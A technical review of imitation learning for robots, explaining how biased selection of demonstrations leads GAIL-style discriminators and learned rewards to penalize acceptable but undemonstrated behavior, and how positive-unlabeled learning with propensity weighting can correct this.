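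The model gave low scores to stretches where the arm jittered or waved about. A designer who cares only that the block ends up on the stack would accept many of the runs containing them. A strict cutoff gives those runs zero propensity, along with any recoveries from a fumble in them. Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards whole demonstrations even when parts of them are good.

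Gandhi and colleagues filter new demonstrations by how closely they match a first operator's. They train five networks on the first operator's demonstrations. In states where the five agree, a new movement far from their prediction counts as incompatible. Where they disagree, every movement counts as compatible, because the policy needs more data there. When more than 5% of a run's movements are completely incompatible, the system rejects the run and shows the new demonstrator where it differed.

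Because software applies this rule to recorded movements, the selection at this step satisfies SAR, and an engineer could compute it. Keeping the rejected successes would provide examples of acceptable behavior that the demonstrations exclude, without any extra recording. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the first operator's preferences as the truth, so if she pours the cereal before the milk, it steers everyone after her to do the same.

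### Moments of the same run

A discriminator often classifies single states even though the demonstrator chooses whole runs. Twenty runs of 200 states each supply 4,000 training examples but only 20 choices. Recording more frames per second doesn't make a rarely used route more likely to appear in those 20 runs. Because the states within a run are not independent draws, the sample sizes in the theory correspond more closely to the number of runs than to the number of states.

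Because states are recorded in whole runs, a slow run contributes more of them than a quick one. If two people record 50 runs each, one taking 100 steps per run and the other 200, the slower person supplies two thirds of the states. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced robomimic, found that its less skilled operators' runs took longer, so those operators' share of the pooled states is larger than their share of the runs.

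The bias also varies within a demonstration. Kuhar and colleagues point out that every complete demonstration of placing a nut on a peg ends in much the same way. Near such a shared ending, the demonstrator's states look like everyone else's, so the bias is small. It can be extreme in the middle, where routes diverge.

Whether this source satisfies SAR depends on the choice of x, because a whole trajectory includes the earlier moments that shaped the later ones and a single state does not. Mandlekar and colleagues list past actions and the history of the episode, along with the control device, among the things that can influence a person's next movement. Consistent with this, cloning with a network that remembers earlier steps did much better than plain cloning on their longest tasks. On a task where two arms pass a hammer between them, success rose from 17% to 71% with one operator's data.

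### Why collectors narrow demonstrations on purpose

Much of the narrowness in demonstrations is deliberate, because consistent demonstrations are easier to clone. If half the demonstrations pass a table on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average movement, which goes straight into the table. More flexible models avoid this averaging but still have to learn both routes from the same amount of data.

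Mandlekar and colleagues compared 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator with 300 from six other people. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations. The table gives success rates for placing a square nut on a rod.

| Demonstrations | Number | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
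| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Two experienced of the six | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two inexperienced of the six | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Both methods performed better when trained on one person's 200 runs than on six people's 300. But adding the inexperienced pair's data to the experienced pair's hurt plain cloning and helped cloning with memory, so the effect of inconsistency depends on the learner. The six people also differ in both style and skill, so comparing them with one person doesn't separate the two effects.

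The same mixture appears in experiments by Gandhi and colleagues. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations of the square-nut task succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding 50 from the same operator raised this to 54.3%, while adding 50 from a less proficient operator lowered it to 27.3%. Their food-plating test, in which a robot arm slides a fried egg from a pan onto a plate, comes closer to isolating style. A policy trained on 15 demonstrations of tilting the pan forward succeeded 60% of the time. Four users then added five demonstrations each without guidance, some tilting the pan sideways, and success fell to 30% on average. When the same users were guided toward the original technique, their demonstrations raised it to 85%. Every user did the unguided round first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

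Variety can also help, depending on what varies. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a dataset of first-person video of skilled work, reviews this evidence. In an earlier robot study, pooling data from several operators and robots made a single task harder to learn, but pooling across many tasks overcame the problem. No controlled study of pretraining on such video has varied the number of people while holding the hours of recording fixed. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), variety of tasks helped more than extra demonstrations per task, while variety among experts could hurt, partly because people work at different speeds. Correcting for speed improved the policies substantially.

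Some recent methods aim for both consistency and coverage. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selects simulated demonstrations to train on alongside a few real ones. It estimates how each demonstration would change the likelihood of a set of test rollouts, gives priority to those that make success more likely, and then favors ones whose effects differ from those of the demonstrations already chosen. On three real-robot tasks, policies trained on this selection beat policies trained on the full pool by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points. For these tasks, however, the method scored demonstrations against successful rollouts from an existing policy. A demonstration of a good strategy that this policy never uses is likely to score poorly, so the selection can favor behavior the policy already produces.

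*OneDemo* (2026) shows most clearly that a dataset can cover a wide range of positions without covering many ways to do a task. Its developers generate a whole training set from a single demonstration by adapting it to new object positions. Across nine tasks, the generated data covered between 0.990 and 1.016 times the range of positions in a standard dataset. The robot's movements varied less, and policies trained on the generated data succeeded more often. This is close to ideal for cloning, because the policy needs only one reliable strategy for every starting position. A reward model trained on the same data would have thousands of demonstrations but, apart from small variations, only one example of how to do the task.

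## How the learned reward comes to punish acceptable behavior

In the robot example, the designer accepts routes A and B equally, but the demonstrator takes route A nine times in ten. At the true class prior of 0.6, the SCAR formula scores route B at 0.2 and route A at 1.8. A probability can't exceed 1, so a real classifier would give route A a score just below 1, such as 0.99. Suppose a collision scores 0.01. The harm from route B's low score depends on how the engineer uses that score.

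### From score to reward

*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) applies GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), to a humanoid robot that walks and reaches. Orsini and colleagues also tested log D. A third reward, log D − log(1 − D), is the sum of these two. A safety filter blocks any behavior that scores below a cutoff, here 0.5, instead of assigning a reward.

| Behavior | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) | Filter at 0.5 |
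|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (acceptable) | 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.01 | 4.6 | allows |
| Route B (acceptable) | 0.2 | 0.22 | −1.6 | −1.4 | blocks |
| Collision | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 | blocks |

Route B earns a positive reward under GAIL's formula, but training still makes it rarer. Suppose the agent receives its reward once, at the end of each run. Common training algorithms make a run more frequent if its reward is above the agent's average and less frequent if it is below. When the agent takes route A in 30% of its runs, route B in 30% and hits the table in 40%, the average is 1.45. Route B's reward is 1.23 below the average and a collision's is 1.44 below, so the first updates discourage a good crossing almost as strongly as a crash. If the reward is log D instead, the average is −2.3 and route B starts out above it. Route B then becomes more common until collisions are so rare that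 its reward falls below the average.

Under all three formulas, the policy with the highest reward always takes route A. This is harmless while route A is open and safe, but not when it becomes worse than it was in the demonstrations. Suppose a crate narrows route A so that the robot sometimes hits the table, while route B is clear. A designer who accepts both routes would want the robot to switch as soon as route A carried any extra risk. Under GAIL's formula, the agent keeps choosing route A until about 95% of its attempts end in a collision, because a 5% chance of a reward of 4.6 is still worth more on average than a guaranteed 0.22. This collision rate limit is about 65% under the third formula and 35% under log D. If route B also scored 0.99, the limit would be zero under all three.

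Those figures assume a frozen reward model, but GAIL keeps training its discriminator, which reduces the error. With the 90/10 demonstrations and the rollouts above, the best discriminator scores route A at 0.75 and route B at 0.25. The agent shifts toward route A, route B becomes rarer among the rollouts, and route B's score rises. In theory, training settles when the agent also takes route A 90% of the time. But if the demonstrator never shows route B, its score stays at zero however rarely the agent uses it, and the agent learns to abandon it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a variant, InfoGAIL, that gives the policy a code for switching between several modes of behavior. Its discriminator does not use the code and still separates expert from agent, so a route that nobody demonstrated still scores zero.

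### When the demonstrated route is blocked

Suppose someone parks a trolley across route A, and the scores for route B and for collisions stay the same. If the reward comes once per run, the robot learns to take route B with further training under all three formulas, because a collision earns even less. The filter does more harm because it rules out both route B and collisions, which score below 0.5, so the robot stays where it is even though route B is safe.

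Many methods give a reward at every step, so the length of a run affects its total reward. Suppose a run lasts at most 100 steps, a crossing takes 20, and driving into the table takes 5 and ends the run. The starting position appears in all the demonstrations and all the rollouts, so we can take its score to be 0.5. The table below gives the total reward for each choice.

| Choice with route A blocked | Steps | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
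|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 100 | 69 | −69 | 0 |
| Take route B | 20 | 4.5 | −32 | −28 |
| Drive into the table | 5 | 0.05 | −23 | −23 |

With GAIL's reward, the agent does best by standing still until time runs out. With log D, every step has a negative reward, and the agent loses the least by hitting the table. With the third formula, the agent again does best by waiting. If route B had a score of 0.99, crossing by it would earn the most under all three formulas.

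Orsini and colleagues found that on tasks where better behavior meant longer runs, −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst, because the first is always positive and the second always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* had introduced a remedy, which continues every finished run in a special "absorbing" state that the discriminator also scores. When Orsini and colleagues used it, the advantage of −log(1 − D) disappeared. In the blocked-route example, if the absorbing state scores 0.5, the robot no longer gains by crashing, but waiting is now its best option under all three formulas. The remedy corrects the bias toward long or short runs but does not change the low score for route B.

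A discriminator that kept training on rollouts of a stationary robot would eventually lower the score for waiting, and the agent would then try something else. Until then, imitating the demonstrations keeps the agent on a plan that no longer works. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of adversarial methods, in which the agent can copy its teacher so closely that it forces a trajectory unsuited to the current state.

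### When successes count as failures

In the examples so far, the discriminator at least scores demonstrated behavior correctly. In adversarial training those scores can also get worse, because GAIL's negative examples include the agent's successes. Once the agent often succeeds, the discriminator can lower its loss only by relying on incidental features of the expert's recordings, such as the lighting. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an extreme case that can occur early in training, in which the discriminator perfectly separates the expert's behavior from the agent's and scores everything the agent does at 0. The reward is then nearly constant, so the policy cannot learn from it.

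*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* measured how much damage the mislabeled successes do in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and receives a written instruction. On the level GoToLocal, the agent must go to a named object, such as a yellow key. On PickupLoc, the instruction also describes the object by its position, and on PutNextLocal the agent must put one object beside another. The discriminator took the whole run and the instruction as input, and the agent received GAIL's reward once, when it declared the task finished.

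For each level, the largest set of demonstrations was just big enough for behavioral cloning to succeed more than 99% of the time. This took 125,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal, 250,000 for PutNextLocal and 354,000 for PickupLoc. The other two sets were 8 and 64 times smaller.

The diagnostic, called oracle filtering, used the simulator's record of success to remove the agent's successful runs from the negative examples. The agent never received this signal as a reward, so any improvement had to come from a better discriminator. The table shows success rates with the smallest sets of demonstrations, averaged over three random seeds. The last row gives results for the remedy the study proposed for cases where no success signal exists.

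| Method, with 1/64 of the demonstrations | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| Plain GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| GAIL with fake instructions | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

On GoToLocal, removing the mislabeled runs nearly doubled the success rate without adding any demonstrations. The gap was much smaller with the full demonstration sets, where plain GAIL reached 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9%. False negatives therefore did the most harm when demonstrations were scarce, as they usually are in robotics.

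The remedy uses the fact that success depends on the instruction. Suppose the agent is told to "go to the yellow key" and does so. The method pairs this run with another instruction, such as "go to the green ball", and uses the pair as a negative example, instead of labeling the run a failure at its original instruction. The run almost certainly fails the new instruction. The expert's runs keep their own instructions and serve as positive examples.

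If the fake instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room, the discriminator can still spot the mismatch without looking at what the agent did. The method therefore adds a second discriminator, which learns to tell the expert's finished runs from the same runs cut short, and averages the two rewards. On the smallest GoToLocal set, the fake instructions alone gave 90.3%, and adding the second discriminator raised this to 98.9%.

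On PutNextLocal, the fake instructions did much better than oracle filtering, even though filtering had access to the true outcomes. This may be because fake instructions supply harder negatives. To reject a completed task paired with the wrong instruction, the discriminator must check which object went where, while most ordinary failures are easy to recognize.

The study's test of an auxiliary discriminator also supports the diagnosis. This discriminator compared agent runs with expert runs without seeing the instruction, which put the agent's successes back among the negatives. Adding it to the fake instructions cut the success rate from 91.4% to 59.4% on the smallest PutNextLocal set but made little difference on the larger sets.

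The problem also arises with a single task. On GoToRedBall, where the instruction never changes, plain GAIL succeeded 78.5% of the time with the smallest demonstration set and 99.7% with oracle filtering. Fake instructions need at least two possible tasks, so the study trained an agent on GoToLocal and tested it on GoToRedBall, where it succeeded 98.9% of the time. An engineer whose robot has only one task would likewise have to design a wider family of tasks and record demonstrations for it.

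These remedies would treat an undemonstrated route differently. Oracle filtering would remove every successful run by route B from the negatives, because the simulator can detect that the robot arrived. With only collisions left as negatives, even a few demonstrations of route B would be enough for a high score. Fake instructions offer less protection, because if the expert never takes route B, every run by that route appears as a negative under some wrong instruction, and the discriminator can treat the route itself as a sign of failure. Two earlier remedies that the study mentions depend on the discriminator's scores. One ends episodes early when the agent is doing well, and the other leaves the agent's most highly rewarded states out of the negatives. The second would leave out route A, which scores 0.99, but still count route B, which scores 0.2, as a failure.

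### Treating rollouts as unlabeled

Xu and Denil had already proposed a remedy that requires neither a success signal nor a choice of instructions. Their method trains the discriminator on the floored PU risk, with the rollouts as the unlabeled data:

π · E_demos[ℓ₁] + max(−β, E_rollouts[ℓ₀] − π · E_demos[ℓ₀]).

The allowance β lets the second term fall slightly below zero, because estimates from small batches are noisy. Xu and Denil set β to zero for imitation. The logarithmic form of the loss in their paper swaps the demonstrations and rollouts in the second term. Orsini and colleagues give the correct version. The reward is still −log(1 − D).

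Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks, in which a two-legged figure walks forward, a robot arm lifts a banana-shaped object, and a robot arm stacks a red block on a blue one. An expert policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminator saw only images, while the agent's policy received exact positions, so differences in performance would reflect the quality of the reward.

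Xu and Denil ran each method five times. On walking, all the methods performed almost as well as the expert. On lifting, GAIL without regularization (measures that discourage a network from memorizing) learned nothing. GAIL with heavy regularization did better, and the PU version learned faster still and came close to the expert. On stacking, the regularized GAIL discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU version fell short of the best possible performance but beat GAIL by a wide margin.

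They also tracked how the lifting discriminators scored recordings outside the training data. Both the GAIL and PU discriminators correctly rejected held-out failures. The GAIL discriminator kept classifying the training demonstrations as successes, but as training went on, it classified fewer and fewer held-out expert runs as successes. The expert was equally competent in both sets, so the discriminator must have been memorizing the training recordings. The PU discriminator classified all the expert runs in both sets as successes throughout.

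A drop in the learned reward on new recordings from the same expert is a useful warning sign for engineers, because the reward will also be low for good behavior from anyone else. A high reward on those recordings doesn't rule out the problem, since they show the expert's usual way of lifting. A discriminator can accept all of them and still reject a different grip.

The class prior acted partly as a tuning parameter. Xu and Denil used 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. If these values measured the share of successful rollouts, the highest should be for walking, which every method mastered, and the lowest for stacking. The true share also rises as the agent improves, so no fixed value could be right throughout training. On lifting, the share of rollouts that the discriminator classed as successful approached the prior of 0.5 by the end. Xu and Denil count this as correct,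 but the loss pushes the discriminator toward that share. The agent was nearly as good as the expert by then, although the stored rollouts also included its earlier failures.

Xu and Denil also used the PU loss to build something close to the safety filter. A reward model learns from states with known scores, and a discriminator learns which states resemble the scored ones. Where the discriminator's output D is 0.5 or less, the method sets the reward to zero. On the stacking task, an agent could then no longer earn reward by hiding all the objects from the camera. On the lifting task, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

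However, the filter treats unfamiliar and bad states alike. If nobody had scored any crossings by route B, the discriminator could set the reward for those crossings to zero even where the reward model would have rated them correctly. In Xu and Denil's experiments, the scored states came from every stage of an expert's training, from random movement to mastery, so they covered far more than polished demonstrations would.

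### What the two studies did not vary

Both studies show that an agent learns worse when training counts its successes as failures. Oracle filtering isolates this effect better because it changes only which runs are used as negatives. Xu and Denil replace the whole loss, so some of their gain may come from the new loss's regularizing effect.

Neither study varied how the demonstrations were selected. The BabyAI experiments changed only the number of demonstrations, and each of Xu and Denil's tasks had one expert policy. An agent in these experiments could fail because it had too few examples or because the discriminator memorized them, but the experiments did not test what happens to a good strategy that the expert avoids.

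The PU correction also assumes SCAR, because it uses the expert's demonstrations to represent all acceptable behavior. Xu and Denil claim in their abstract to improve GAIL "without any additional assumptions", which is fair as a description of the data, since the method uses the same demonstrations and rollouts as GAIL. But the loss also depends on a class prior and on random selection, and there is no reason to expect the expert policy in these tasks to select behavior at random. The method may still tolerate moderate bias. In the robot example, route B counts as acceptable under the floored loss if the prior is right and the demonstrations include at least a few crossings by that route.

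One of Xu and Denil's experiments comes close to testing biased selection. On the lifting task, they changed the shape of the distractor objects, which were 5 cm cubes in the demonstrations and 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks in the agent's environment. A discriminator could therefore tell every demonstration from every rollout by the distractors' shape. The PU versions outperformed the versions that treated rollouts as negatives, both for imitation and for the filtered reward model. The filtered reward model with the floor stayed near optimal.

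This is an extreme selection problem because no rollout looks like any demonstration. If the classifier could see the blocks clearly, a prior estimated from the data would be zero. Xu and Denil fixed the prior by hand, which pushes the classifier to accept some rollouts despite the difference in shape, presumably those that look most like successful lifts. This works because the distractors are irrelevant to the task. A new route or grip, however, changes the movement the classifier has to judge, so the classifier could as easily group the rollout with the failures as with the successes.

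A direct test would keep the number of demonstrations fixed, change the split between two known routes from 50/50 to 90/10 to 100/0, and record the reward for successful runs on each route. Blocking the favored route after training would then show whether a lower reward for the other route affects the agent's behavior.

### Later experiments

Later work has examined the number and quality of demonstrations. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) varied both on five simulated control tasks, with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data optimal. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) treats the demonstrations as unlabeled because some may be poor, and gradually favors those that the current agent cannot yet match. It still treats the agent's own runs as negative examples, so it does not protect a good strategy that is missing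 from the demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents in a study that compared Xu and Denil's positive-unlabeled (PU) loss with six other ways of regularizing the discriminator. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, did best overall. The PU loss did better on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. The PU loss was sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate, and a prior of 0.7 worked well on most tasks.

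The result for human data is suggestive because people have habits that a discriminator can learn to recognize. Orsini and colleagues mention pauses before a movement, and they suspect that a discriminator overfits more easily to human quirks than to those of a trained policy. But their human and synthetic demonstrations differ in several ways. For example, the people decided when the task was finished, so their runs varied in length, while the agent's always lasted 200 steps. With these differences and only two tasks, the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

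Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021) come closer in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, using demonstrations that cover only part of the possible states. Their reward is an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal, learned from demonstrations and the agent's own experience, and they report that it generalizes better than earlier imitation methods. This reward could in principle credit route B for bringing the robot nearer to the far wall. However, their experiments vary which states the demonstrations cover, not which of two good actions the expert takes in the same state. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024), which replaces the usual discriminator with a diffusion model, also reports better generalization. Its plots show that the learned reward extends to states missing from the expert's data, but they don't compare a demonstrated strategy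 with an equally good one that the expert never used.

*Stack more levels* (2026), which aims at humanlike play in a Mario game, deliberately selects demonstrations by style. From 220 recordings of people playing, it takes 50 short runs to train a "runner", 50 with many kills for a "killer" and 50 with many coins for a "collector". The sets overlap, and 95 recordings remain for evaluation. Each agent receives the game's reward for its style plus a weight times log D − log(1 − D), where D is its discriminator's score for the move. A coin-gathering detour can therefore be a positive example for the collector and absent from the runner's demonstrations, although it is equally competent play. The killer's weight is 2.9, so a move scored at 0.2 lowers its reward by about 4 points. This penalty is intended, because the designer wants a narrow style, but a designer who wanted any competent play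 and had only the killer's 50 recordings would train the agent with the same penalty.

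## Weighting demonstrations by their chance of being shown

The PU loss in Xu and Denil's experiments gives every demonstration the same weight, which is right only if the demonstrator picks at random from all acceptable behavior. If she shows some good grips less often than others, and an engineer knows how much less often, the engineer can give demonstrations of those grips more weight, as pollsters do with groups that seldom answer the phone. PU learning also needs a correction for the good runs she did not show, because they are in the unlabeled data, where the loss counts them as failures.

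### What one demonstration stands for

If a supervisor labels an acceptable run of some kind with probability e, each labeled run of that kind represents 1/e acceptable runs on average, of which 1/e − 1 are unlabeled. Bekker and colleagues use this to define a propensity-weighted risk. Each labeled run counts as a positive with weight 1/e and as a negative with weight 1 − 1/e, while each unlabeled run counts as a negative with weight 1. The weight 1 − 1/e is zero or negative, so on average it cancels the unlabeled acceptable runs that were counted as negatives.

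In this example, the supervisor labels 40% of the good handle grips and 10% of the good rim grips, and the data also include 100 runs in which the arm drops the mug.

| Runs in the pool | Number | Labeled | Weight as positive | Weight as negative | Positives after weighting | Negatives after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good handle grips | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 50 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Good rim grips | 50 | 5 | 10 | −9 | 50 | 45 − 45 = 0 |
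| Dropped mugs | 100 | 0 | none | none | 0 | 100 |

The weighted totals match the truth, although the supervisor labeled only 25 runs and nobody marked a failure. Written as a loss over n runs, the estimate is

(1/n) · [ Σ_labeled ( (1/eᵢ) ℓ₁(xᵢ) + (1 − 1/eᵢ) ℓ₀(xᵢ) ) + Σ_unlabeled ℓ₀(xᵢ) ].

The weighted loss is unbiased. An acceptable run has a label with probability e, in which case it contributes (1/e) ℓ₁ + (1 − 1/e) ℓ₀. Otherwise it contributes ℓ₀. Its average contribution is ℓ₁ + (e − 1) ℓ₀ + (1 − e) ℓ₀ = ℓ₁, the same as in a fully labeled pool. An unacceptable run never gets a label, so it always contributes ℓ₀, which also matches its loss in a fully labeled pool.

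In practice the engineer has only an estimate ê. The average contribution of an acceptable run is then (e/ê) ℓ₁ + (1 − e/ê) ℓ₀, and the gap between the true risk and the expected estimate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ (1 − eᵢ/êᵢ) (ℓ₁(xᵢ) − ℓ₀(xᵢ)).

Because of the factor yᵢ, errors in ê matter only for acceptable runs. SCAR is the special case in which the engineer uses ê = c = 0.25 for every grip. A good rim grip then counts as 40% acceptable and 60% unacceptable, so its best score is 0.4, below the usual cutoff.

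Underestimating the chance of being shown is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the engineer believes that the supervisor labels 5% of the good rim grips when she labels 10%, each good rim grip contributes 2ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ to the estimated loss on average. With the logarithmic loss, this contribution falls without limit as the score approaches 1, so training pushes the score toward 1 unless failed rim grips with the same features keep it lower. Bekker and colleagues likewise expect underestimated propensities to produce more biased models, which overestimate how common acceptable behavior is.

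### What small propensities cost

A weight of 10 makes the estimate depend heavily on a few runs. Bekker and colleagues bound the distance between the weighted risk and the true risk, but their bound does not depend on the propensity e. It uses the largest unweighted loss, although the sum multiplies the loss of a labeled run with e = 0.1 by ten, so the bound is too tight when propensities are small.

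In *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022) show how the error bound depends on e_m, the smallest propensity of any acceptable behavior. They count mistakes instead of using a logarithmic loss, so the weighted loss ranges over an interval of length 2/e_m − 1, which is 19 for e_m = 0.1 and 1 for a fully labeled pool. Their theorem covers a pool of n runs and a family of classifiers that has VC dimension V and contains the best possible classifier. If the engineer knows e for the labeled runs, the learned classifier's error exceeds the best classifier's by at most a constant times √(V/(n·e_m)). The bound improves to about V/(n·e_m·h), up to a logarithmic factor, if P(y = 1 | x) is always at least h/2 away from one half.

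Apart from the logarithm, the upper bound depends on the size of the pool and the smallest propensity only through their product. Lowering e_m from 0.4 to 0.1 therefore loosens the bound about as much as discarding three quarters of the runs. Coudray and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no learning rule can avoid the factor 1/e_m, even one given the propensities.

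They also report when an engineer can skip the correction and treat every unlabeled run as a failure. With enough data and a cutoff of one half, the decisions are correct if the propensity e(x) is at least 1/(2P(y = 1 | x)) wherever a run is more likely acceptable than not. A grip that always works needs a propensity of at least 0.5, and one that works 70% of the time needs about 0.71. Few supervisors label half of the good runs, and borderline good runs tend to have the lowest propensities.

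### Separate collections and the two routes

In imitation, only the ratio e(x)/c has meaning, because demonstrations and rollouts come from separate collections. The weight is its inverse, the density ratio w(x) = f₊(x) / f_l(x), and the PU risk becomes

π · E_demos[w ℓ₁] + E_rollouts[ℓ₀] − π · E_demos[w ℓ₀].

In *PUe*, Wang and colleagues divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so the engineer needs to know e only up to a constant factor. For example, a mistake that halves every estimate of e cancels out.

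In the route example, the agent's successes divide evenly between routes A and B, but nine out of ten demonstrations take route A. The weights are 0.5/0.9 for A and 0.5/0.1 for B, a ratio of 1 to 9. With 50 demonstrations, 45 taking route A and 5 taking route B, the choice of weights has the following effects.

| Weights for A and B | Weighted share of B | Estimated chance that A is acceptable | Estimated chance that B is acceptable | Effective number of demonstrations |
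|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 1 and 5 | 36% | 1.29 | 0.71 | 29 |
| 1 and 9 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 1 and 20 | 69% | 0.62 | 1.38 | 10 |

The last column is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of demonstrations whose plain average would be about as noisy as the weighted average over all 50. For weights of 1 and 9 it is 90²/450 = 18. Most of the noise comes from the small number of B demonstrations. A demonstrator with the same habits could easily have recorded three or seven of them, which would make the weighted share of B 36% or 59%.

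Only the third row is unbiased, but the second may be more useful to an engineer. Capping the larger weight at 5 leaves route B with a score of 0.71, well above one half, and raises the effective number from 18 to 29.

These weights are right only for the agent's current behavior, because f₊ is the mix of acceptable runs among its rollouts. They have to be updated as training changes the agent, even if the demonstrator's habits stay fixed. Suppose that after more training, 54% of the agent's rollouts take route A, 6% take route B and 40% still hit the table. Its successes now divide 90/10, as the demonstrations do, so the correct weights are equal. Keeping the weights of 1 and 9 would give route A a score of 0.6 × 0.5/0.54 = 0.56, which is the original error with the routes swapped.

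The methods for estimating e assume a single pool of labeled and unlabeled examples. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, consider feature-dependent selection natural only in that setting. An engineer can build such a pool by mixing the demonstrations, which are the labeled runs, with the agent's latest rollouts. For example, 50 demonstrations and 100 rollouts of the original agent contain 75 runs by route A, 45 of them labeled, and 35 by route B, 5 of them labeled. The propensities in this pool are 0.6 for route A and 0.14 for route B, and they change whenever the agent does.

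### Why selection must depend on fewer features

If e(x) and P(y = 1 | x) can be any functions of the features, setting e = 1 everywhere and treating every unlabeled run as a failure always fits the data. Bekker and colleagues rule this out by assuming that e depends only on a known subset of the features, the propensity attributes. This is sometimes obviously true, as when a supervisor chooses runs from video and cannot see the gripper's force readings. The readings can then help predict whether a run is acceptable, but they do not affect whether she labels an acceptable run.

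When the propensity attributes are discrete, the engineer can sort the runs into strata, which are groups with identical propensity attributes. Every acceptable run in a stratum has the same chance of being labeled, so SCAR holds there, and the engineer can use existing SCAR methods to estimate a separate class prior for each stratum. Each stratum needs its own identifying assumption, usually that some acceptable runs in it could not be mistaken for failures. In Bekker and Davis's example of classifying web pages as commercial or not, a page with a "buy" button is commercial regardless of which tags the labeler saw when choosing pages.

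The result can depend on which features the engineer names as propensity attributes. Suppose that 6 of the 30 rollouts by route B scrape a table leg, and that no demonstration does. If the engineer names the route, the learner compares B demonstrations only with B rollouts. The largest prior that fits is 24/30 = 0.8, the 24 clean B runs score 1, and the 6 scraping runs score 0. If the engineer names the scraping instead, the clean runs by both routes form one stratum, the demonstrations in it are still 90% A, and a clean B run scores 0.14. Naming the route assumes that the choice between A and B is a matter of taste. The engineer has to supply this assumption, because it cannot be confirmed from the recordings.

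Stratifying also splits the data into smaller groups. Three yes-or-no attributes make eight groups, ten make 1,024, and a continuous attribute such as table height puts almost every run in its own group.

### Estimating both functions by expectation-maximization

Bekker and Davis avoid the split by using all the data together to fit one classifier f(x) for acceptability and one model e(x) for selection. Their algorithm, SAR-EM, uses expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data (here the true classes) is missing. It has five steps.

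1. Train a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled runs, and use it to build starting versions of f and e.
2. Estimate the chance ŷ that each run is acceptable. A labeled run gets 1, and an unlabeled run gets f(1 − e) / (1 − f·e).
3. Retrain f with every unlabeled run included twice, as a positive with weight ŷ and as a negative with weight 1 − ŷ.
4. Retrain e, using only the propensity attributes, to predict which runs have labels. Each run has weight ŷ, so probable failures hardly count.
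5. Repeat from step 2 until the propensities stop changing.

Step 2 matters most because it accounts for how often the demonstrator shows good runs of each kind. Suppose f gives an unlabeled run a 50% chance of being acceptable. If the demonstrator shows 80% of the good runs of that kind, the missing label is strong evidence against the run, and ŷ falls to 0.17. If she shows only 10% of them, the missing label is weak evidence, and ŷ falls only to 0.47.

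The algorithm can still drift toward e = 1. In their workshop version, Bekker and Davis counter this by multiplying every propensity by 0.9 in step 2, which attributes more of the missing labels to infrequent labeling. When acceptable and unacceptable runs overlap, Bekker and colleagues advise retraining f at the end on the propensity-weighted risk. They warn against the similar shortcut of averaging the loss over the model's own predicted class probabilities, because a model that accepts everything then has a loss of zero.

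Bekker and Davis tested SAR-EM on 12 tasks that sort newsgroup posts by topic. A positive post's chance of being labeled depended on three common words. It was 73% if the post contained all three and 12.5% if it contained none. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the 12 tasks. F1 combines the share of accepted posts that are positive with the share of positive posts that the classifier accepts.

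| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All true classes known | 0.67–0.89 |
| Propensities known | 0.63–0.82 |
| Propensities estimated by SAR-EM | 0.64–0.80 |
| SCAR assumed, label frequency known | 0.60–0.75 |
| SCAR assumed, label frequency estimated | 0.56–0.66 |
| Separate SCAR model for each stratum | 0.36–0.43 |

Estimating the propensities cost almost nothing compared with knowing them. Separate strata, which are correct in theory, did worse than ignoring the bias.

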